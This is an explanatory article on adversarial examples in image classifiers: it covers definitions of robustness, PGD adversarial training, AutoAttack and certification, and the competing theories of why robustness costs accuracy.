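# Can adversarial training remove adversarial examples, and which classification problems have a robust classifier?

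## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the meaning of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it or changes its output. In the best-known cases, pixel changes too faint for people to notice can make a model switch from the correct label for a photograph to a wrong one. Research on the subject began as a security question. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade both neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) by maliciously altering inputs at test time. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

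Adversarial training, the standard countermeasure, trains a model on altered images of this kind. It makes attacks harder but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and so far it has not removed the weakness. Whether it ever could do so depends partly on the training method and partly on the classification problem, since some problems may have no robust classifier.

### Classifiers, norms and budgets

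An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a research collection of colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

An image of four grey pixels is enough to show an adversarial attack. Its top row is 100 and 110, and its bottom row is 120 and 90. A simple classifier adds up the left column (220), subtracts the right column (200), and returns "left" if the result is positive and "right" if it is negative. Here the score is 20, so the label is "left". An attacker darkens both left pixels and brightens both right pixels by 8 levels out of 255. The rows become 92, 118 and 112, 98. Each change lowers the score by 8, so together they reduce it by 32 to −12, and the label flips to "right".

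Researchers measure the size of an alteration with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, in this case 8. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, in this case √(4 × 8²) = 16. Changing only one pixel, by 16, would give the same ℓ2 norm but raise the ℓ∞ norm to 16. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's standard leaderboard, rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The two budgets permit quite different attacks. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one colour value through half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each.

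Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every alteration within the budget.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Suppose the true label of a four-pixel image is whichever column is brighter. Then the classifier above was correct to output "right", because the right column is brighter after the alteration. Whether the attacker has produced an adversarial example depends on what we compare the new output with.

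*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three competing definitions of an adversarial example. Here *h* is the classifier, *c* is the true labelling, *x* is the original input and *x′* is the altered input. Under the prediction-change definition, *x′* is adversarial if *h(x′)* differs from *h(x)*, whatever the true labels are. Under the error-region definition, it is adversarial if *h(x′)* differs from *c(x′)*, meaning that the classifier gets the altered input's own true label wrong. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it is adversarial if *h(x′)* differs from *c(x)*, because the altered input should keep the original's label whatever it now looks like.

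The table applies all three to the altered four-pixel image, for the perfect classifier and two biased ones. One biased classifier adds 15 to every score, so it leans towards "left", and the other subtracts 25, so it leans towards "right".

| Classifier | Output on original (truth: left) | Output on altered image (truth: right) | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
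| Perfect | left | right | yes | no | yes |
| Adds 15 | left | left | no | yes | no |
| Subtracts 25 | right | right | no | no | yes |

A perfect classifier has no error-region adversarial examples, because it makes no errors. Under the other two definitions, it is vulnerable at every input whose true label an attacker can change within the budget, and in some problems that is every input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the label records whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so with a budget of one bit, the correct function fails on every input when judged by whether it keeps the original label.

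The classifier that adds 15 has the opposite fault, since its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. Diochnos and colleagues calculated how much the definitions can differ in this way, using random bit strings and rules of the form "yes if all of these bits are 1". If the true rule lists 10 bits and the learned rule lists 100, an attacker needs to flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, so the rule looks very robust. But the attacker needs at most 11 flips on average to reach an input that the rule misclassifies. The learned rule returns "no" for almost every input, and it still returns "no" after the attacker has switched on the few bits that make "yes" correct.

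Both groups prefer the error-region definition for theory, and it matches the ordinary idea of a mistake. But as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually can't measure it because they have no labels for the altered inputs. Benchmarks therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the label of the original picture. The choice may hardly matter for accurate classifiers and small perturbation budgets. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that the three definitions nearly coincide as long as close images almost always share a true label. RobustBench relies on the same assumption, using budgets that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should not change.

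A label-changing perturbation is a change within the budget that makes the correct label different or unclear. Large budgets allow such changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniformly grey square. Every picture can become the same square, so no single label for it can be correct for all the original pictures.

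Real pictures also don't always have one true label. A blurred photograph might show a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. The Bayes classifier gives each input its most probable label, so it would label such photographs "cat" and be wrong on 30 per cent of them. No classifier has a lower error on unaltered inputs, but the Bayes classifier may not be robust. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) constructs a counterpart for attacked inputs. This classifier maximises the probability of labelling a new input correctly and giving the same label to every altered version within the attack budget. Other theorists call a classifier with the lowest possible error under attack an adversarial Bayes classifier. In many of the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), its boundary between classes is close to that of the ordinary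 Bayes classifier.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower the average of a loss *L(θ, x, y)*, a number that shrinks as the network gives more probability to the correct label *y*. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

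The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding, for fixed weights, the alteration δ that produces the largest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no attack within the budget could succeed. The label *y* stays fixed when the image changes, so the objective uses the corrupted-instance definition. For the four-pixel image above, it would train the classifier to return "left" for an image whose right column is brighter.

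One training step begins with the attack. The algorithm takes a training picture, jumps to a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel so that the loss rises. It moves every pixel a fixed amount α in that direction and then projects, meaning that it pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge:

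$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

This is projected gradient ascent on the loss, though researchers call it projected gradient descent (PGD). On the four-pixel image, with α = 2 and no random start, each move darkens the left pixels and brightens the right ones by 2, so the score goes from 20 to 12, 4, −4 and −12. A fifth move would exceed the budget of 8, so the projection undoes it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of size 2 with a budget of 8.

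The algorithm then updates the weights by computing the gradient of the loss at the attacked picture, this time with respect to θ, and taking an ordinary training step to lower the loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating the attacked picture as fixed during this step. Under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst alteration gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate those conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

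To test how well the attack approximates the worst-case loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five pictures per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods find nothing much worse, but it cannot exclude an isolated alteration that gradients do not lead to. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so it carries no guarantee.

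### Attacks, AutoAttack and certificates

A successful attack on a picture shows that the classifier is not robust there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it drops as attacks improve. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all at the same budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer.

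A weak attack can make a defence look robust when it isn't. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct label rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so gradient ascent makes no progress. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one published defence that kept 89.48% accuracy against a PGD variant using the usual loss, but 0.00% against a variant whose loss ignores the overall scale of the scores.

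Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are these PGD variants, with step sizes that halve automatically when progress stalls. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the network's scores, so it works even when gradients vanish. In RobustBench each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified, and a picture counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the figure fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and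 its result is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof, computed for a given classifier and input, that no alteration below a stated size changes the output. For the four-pixel classifier the proof takes one line. The score is 20, and moving every pixel by one level lowers it by at most 4, so the label cannot change while every pixel moves by less than 5. Deep networks need heavier machinery. One approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that its scores can move per unit of movement in the input. In the ℓ2 norm, if the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin *M*, the output is stable within a distance of

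$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

A margin of 1 with *L* = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.71. Networks not designed for certification also have a Lipschitz constant, but the easily computed estimate of it, the product of the layers' constants, is usually so large that the certified radius is tiny. Randomized smoothing instead classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a majority vote, which gives a certificate that holds with high probability. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The four-pixel classifier that adds 15 has a larger certified radius at the original image than the perfect classifier does, and this is why it mislabels the altered image.

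Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a correct label and a certificate for the full budget, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two are sometimes close. Croce and Hein report a model for handwritten digits with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%. Often they are far apart. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their verifier certified none of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and they put the certified accuracy at about zero. A verifier that runs out of time has not found an attack, so the network may well be nearly as robust as AutoAttack suggests, but nobody has proved it. They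 then trained a second network of the same design with an extra loss term that tracks the range of values each layer could take under any permitted alteration. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 36.69%, but its certified accuracy was 35.84%.

### Four questions about robustness

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) lists four possible causes of low robust accuracy: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

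For a given definition of robustness, whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the data and the budget. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) requires the classifier to label everything within the budget of a random input correctly, with probability above 0.99, but allows it to be "efficient or inefficient", so it counts even if no real computer could run it. Under the error-region definition, a robust classifier exists whenever there is a true labelling, because the true labelling is itself robust. A robust classifier can fail to exist only under the definitions that require a constant output within the budget.

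A robust classifier in the error-region sense can exist even when no amount of data is enough to identify it. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with bit strings whose first two bits always agree. The label is either always a copy of the first bit or always a copy of the second, and a learner cannot tell which from the data because the two bits match. The learner can still label every natural input perfectly. But once an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two rules give different labels, and any learner errs on at least half of the attacked inputs, averaged over the two rules.

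Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may require an infeasible amount of computation. Proving that one exists does not make it easier to find. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist for a broad class of data distributions, but says that its results do not in general provide an algorithm for constructing one.

The last question is whether adversarial training finds a robust classifier. It cannot if none exists, but a failed training run is only weak evidence that none exists. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the single-step attack at large budgets, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to PGD. Networks with the same architecture, trained against PGD at the same budget, resisted PGD on a large share of test pictures.

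## Why robustness can cost accuracy, and when it need not

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, despite years of work on the method. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) lists this trade-off as one of the method's two longstanding problems, along with the amount of computation it needs. Theorists disagree about the cause. Some attribute the trade-off to the data, in which case no training method can avoid it. Others attribute it to the network, the size of the training set or the algorithm, in which case a better choice of these could remove it. Both sides have proofs, which are compatible because they concern different classification problems, and the remaining dispute is over which of those problems are most like classifying photographs.

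### A problem where high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, *x*₁, equals the label with probability *p* and its opposite otherwise. A further *d* weak features each follow a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

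$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong for about one in 700 inputs. A classifier that uses the sign of this average therefore has a clean accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 95% for one that uses *x*₁ alone.

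An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06*y* from every weak feature, which moves each mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature *x*₁ is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and the classifier that uses only *x*₁ keeps its 95% accuracy.

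A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for every budget of 2η or more. To see why, write *a* for the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and *b* for its error rate on those where it disagrees. The clean error is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and by assumption this is at most δ. Suppose the attacker alters an input with label +1 and strong feature +1. Its weak features now look like those of label −1, so it has the same distribution as an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature disagrees. The classifier has no way to distinguish these two cases, so it is right on the attacked input exactly as often as it is wrong on the unaltered one. Averaged over the two labels,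 that happens with probability *b*. The same reasoning gives *a* for attacked inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the label. Accuracy under this attack is therefore *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and when *p* is at least one half this cannot exceed *p*/(1 − *p*) times the clean error.

With *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound on robust accuracy is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the label in about 500, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors. Even if all 100 errors fall among those 500 inputs, *b* is only 20%, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. The bound is 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves. Raising clean accuracy from 95% toward 100% therefore lowers the bound from 95% toward zero.

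For a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training on this problem gives above 99% clean accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives *p* for both. A weight *w* on a weak feature adds η*w* on average to the score for the correct label, and the attacker can subtract ε*w*. Once ε exceeds η, the attacker can subtract more than the feature adds on average, so adversarial training gives every weak feature zero weight.

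In this problem the weak features together are much better evidence than the strong one, and the budget is large enough to reverse them, so the opposite label is more probable for the perturbed input. The attack is a label-changing perturbation, and the classifier fails only because the corrupted-instance definition keeps the original label as the correct one. Whether the theorem applies to photographs depends on whether a budget such as 8/255 can reverse the evidence in a photograph in the same way.

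### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its output changes. In the problem above, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

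Their own example is more extreme. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always returns "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack, because its output never changes, and this is the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve here.

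This split led Zhang and colleagues to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. For a network whose score *f* is positive for one class and negative for the other, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

where φ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term is small when the original picture gets the right label. The second is small when every altered version gets a score of the same sign as the original, whatever the correct label is. The ordinary adversarial objective has no such separation, because it compares the output on the attacked picture directly with the correct label. The number λ sets the exchange rate. On the striped problem, training tends towards the Bayes classifier as λ grows and towards the constant classifier as λ shrinks.

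The equation holds for every classifier on every problem, including problems where both terms can be zero at once. It therefore does not imply that the trade-off is unavoidable, although the name TRADES and the paper's title suggest that it is. If a wide gap separates two classes, a boundary in the middle of the gap produces neither kind of error. Reducing one term increases the other only where moving the boundary away from some inputs puts others on the wrong side.

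### Predictive features that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers who built the artificial problem, argues that photographs contain weak features of the same kind. It defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst alteration within the budget. The paper claims that standard datasets are full of features that are useful but not robust. People overlook these patterns, but ordinary training rewards the use of any signal that improves accuracy.

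Their main experiment removes the link between a picture's visible content and its label. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a target class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture labelled "ship" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. Since the visible content no longer predicted the labels, the new network must have learned mostly from the alterations, and what it learned also held for unaltered pictures.

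A follow-up by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that a small amount of visible information could have leaked into the random version. A second version of the experiment avoids this objection by giving every class a fixed wrong target, so that all dogs, for instance, were labeled as ships. A network that learned from visible content would then classify real dogs as ships and do worse than chance on the test. The accuracy was still 43.7%, and it was 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into broad animal classes.

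In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the training picture. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures, a network trained on them had almost no robustness. Fragility therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

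If this account is right, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using predictive information. But the experiments do not show that a classifier needs the fragile features to reach the highest accuracy. A classifier that made better use of a photograph's visible content might not need them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe an artificial problem with fragile features that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier on this problem, while adversarial training produces the robust one.

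Not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept them as exceptions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to how networks store information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents each concept it detects as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores 100 concepts there, the directions must overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition.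 It works on ordinary inputs because each activates only a few concepts, and the network can learn to ignore the weak interference.

An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 50 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.1 moves the target by 0.01, which is negligible, but activating all 50 moves it by 0.5. The attacker can repeat this at each layer. The resulting change looks like noise because the 50 concepts have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

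Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition through the data, since these networks use more of it when fewer features are active at a time. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, apart from one dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct its activations from a small number of features. The activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct.

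The evidence from the small networks is good because the experimenters controlled the cause. The ResNet18 result is weaker because it fits both accounts. A network that had simply dropped its fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, would also have fewer features to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for changing superposition in a real network and so cannot isolate its effect there. They can also explain why a network trained on the relabelled pictures still learns something useful. On their view, the alterations contain interfering combinations of concepts that are useful for real pictures.

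Ilyas and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to robust training giving up information in the data. Gorton and Lewis instead attribute it to reduced storage capacity, because a network with less overlap between concepts can represent fewer of them. A large enough network could in principle make up for the lost capacity, but no network can robustly use a feature that the attacker can reverse.

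### Simple classifiers and small training sets

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, had already attributed the tradeoff to the classifier instead of the data. His first example resembles the problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has *n* coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and each matches the label with probability 0.51. A linear classifier that adds them up is almost always right if *n* is large. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316. An attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000, so the classifier fails. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has substantial error under this attack. He also proves that among classifiers that add up a subset of the coordinates, higher clean accuracy means lower robust accuracy.

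Yet the problem has an almost perfect robust classifier. It rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding, so a coordinate that the attacker has moved from 1 to 0.5 goes back to 1 and the attack has no effect. In the earlier problem, shifting a normally distributed feature by 2η makes it indistinguishable from a feature of the other class. In Nakkiran's example the original value is easy to recover, so the trade-off exists only for classifiers that are too simple to recover it.

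Rounding is simple to compute, so Nakkiran gives a second example where the robust classifier must be vastly more complex. The input is a string of bits *z* and one extra number that encodes the label as 0 or a small value ε. The label is *g(z)*, where *g* is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the extra number and always be right. An attacker can erase that number, and then the only way to find the label is to compute *g* from the bits. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no fast program is noticeably more accurate than guessing under this attack. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect.

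Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that simplicity is the whole explanation, since deep networks can fit even randomly labelled pictures. They show that too little data can cause a trade-off even when the model class contains a solution that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They study linear regression without noise, where the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly.

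Correctly labelled extra data can make a model less accurate, as an example with three weights shows. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). If we add a second, correctly labelled input, (1, 1, 0), the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by 0.5. If new inputs have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If both variances were 1, it would fall from 1 to 0.5. Enough data to determine all three weights would remove the error.

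Adversarial training likewise adds many altered copies of a limited number of pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite pattern, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it only as the sets grew. Both patterns fit a theoretical result by Min and colleagues that Raghunathan and colleagues discuss. The gap first widens and then closes as data accumulate if the budget is too small to change the true answer, but it remains even with unlimited data if the budget is large enough to do so.

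One remedy is robust self-training, in which researchers train an ordinary network, use it to label many unlabelled pictures, and then train a robust network on both the original and the newly labelled pictures. For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never increases the clean error and that the robust error falls to the level of the clean error. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra pictures raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Since both improved, at least part of the loss in accuracy had come from a shortage of data. But an ordinary network trained with the same extra pictures reached 96.4% clean accuracy, and the theorem does not guarantee that still more pictures would close that gap for deep networks.

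### Distances between differently labelled pictures

If the usual perturbation budgets were large enough to turn one class into another, some pictures with different labels should lie very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet. They used the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

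| Dataset | Smallest distance between two training pictures with different labels | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture with a different label | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The closest differently labelled pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value. An attacker who may change each value by 8 levels cannot make the two pictures identical, even by changing both. Yang and colleagues got these figures after excluding a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 training pictures in SVHN.

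Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. The proof uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, an attacker who moves an input by less than *r* leaves it within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the label stays correct. The measured distances all exceed 2ε, so an accurate and robust labelling of these particular pictures exists. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the artificial problem are not separated, because normal distributions extend without limit and therefore overlap, and that the bound proved for that problem applies only when the attacker's budget is as large as the distance between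 the class means.

The conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between actual pictures do not establish perfect accuracy on the whole distribution the pictures come from, though they expect close pairs to be too rare to appear in test sets. This limitation is serious. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, each with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels will still differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the budget is 0.06. The sample easily passes the separation test, yet no classifier for the underlying problem can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random inputs are nearly always far apart, whatever their labels. If all the pictures in a collection lie more than 2ε apart, a lookup table can classify them robustly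 even when their labels are assigned at random, but it would be no use for new pictures.

The separation result rules out conflicting labels on nearby training pictures as the cause of the trade-off in these datasets. The training runs of Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the networks generalize poorly to new pictures. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of the unaltered training pictures but only 83.5% of the test pictures. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the figures fell to about 93% and 43.5%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, helped somewhat, raising one TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and its clean accuracy slightly. These results agree with the diagnosis of Raghunathan and colleagues, and with the proof in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar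 and colleagues, 2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

### The distance between the robust optimum and the Bayes classifier

A recent theorem drops the restriction to simple classifiers entirely. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider two classes and allow every possible classifier. Each classifier corresponds to a region of the input space that receives label 1. Let *A*₀ be the region of the Bayes classifier and *A*<sub>ε</sub> that of a classifier with the lowest possible robust error for budget ε. Within any bounded part of the space, they prove that

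$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners} \\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth} \end{cases}$$

The distance *d* is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. As the budget shrinks, the best robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one at a known rate. The previous bound, by two of the same researchers, was proportional to ε<sup>1/(*n*+2)</sup> in *n* dimensions. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that factor is 0.999, whereas √ε is 0.18.

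The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that the robust optimum gives label 1 to a point at distance *D* outside the Bayes region, where label 0 is more probable. Changing the label to 0 in a ball of radius *r* around that point corrects the inputs in the ball, but it also creates a new boundary that exposes nearby inputs to attack. Per unit of volume, the correction reduces the robust error in proportion to *D*, and the new boundary increases it in proportion to ε/*r*. If the reduction is larger than the increase, the classifier was not optimal. A ball that fits outside the Bayes region can have a radius of about *D* at most, so *D*² cannot be much larger than ε. If the boundary is smooth, there is room for a ball of fixed size, and *D* is then at most proportional to ε.

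This argument relies on several assumptions. At every point of the space, at least one class must have positive probability density. Near the Bayes boundary, the densities must change at a limited rate, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which makes the Bayes classifier unique. The boundary may have corners but not cusps, and for the faster rate it must be smooth in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm. Photographs may well violate the first assumption, because most combinations of pixel values look like static and belong to no class. That assumption also rules out the completely empty gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues infer from their measurements.

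The 19% bound of Tsipras and colleagues holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and present their own theorem as the complementary case. The two results are compatible for other reasons. The theorem doesn't cover the problem Tsipras and colleagues study, because the strong feature takes only two values and so has no density. The theorem is also informative only when ε is small compared with the scale on which the densities vary, whereas an attacker with a budget of 2η can replace the evidence for one class with the evidence for the other.

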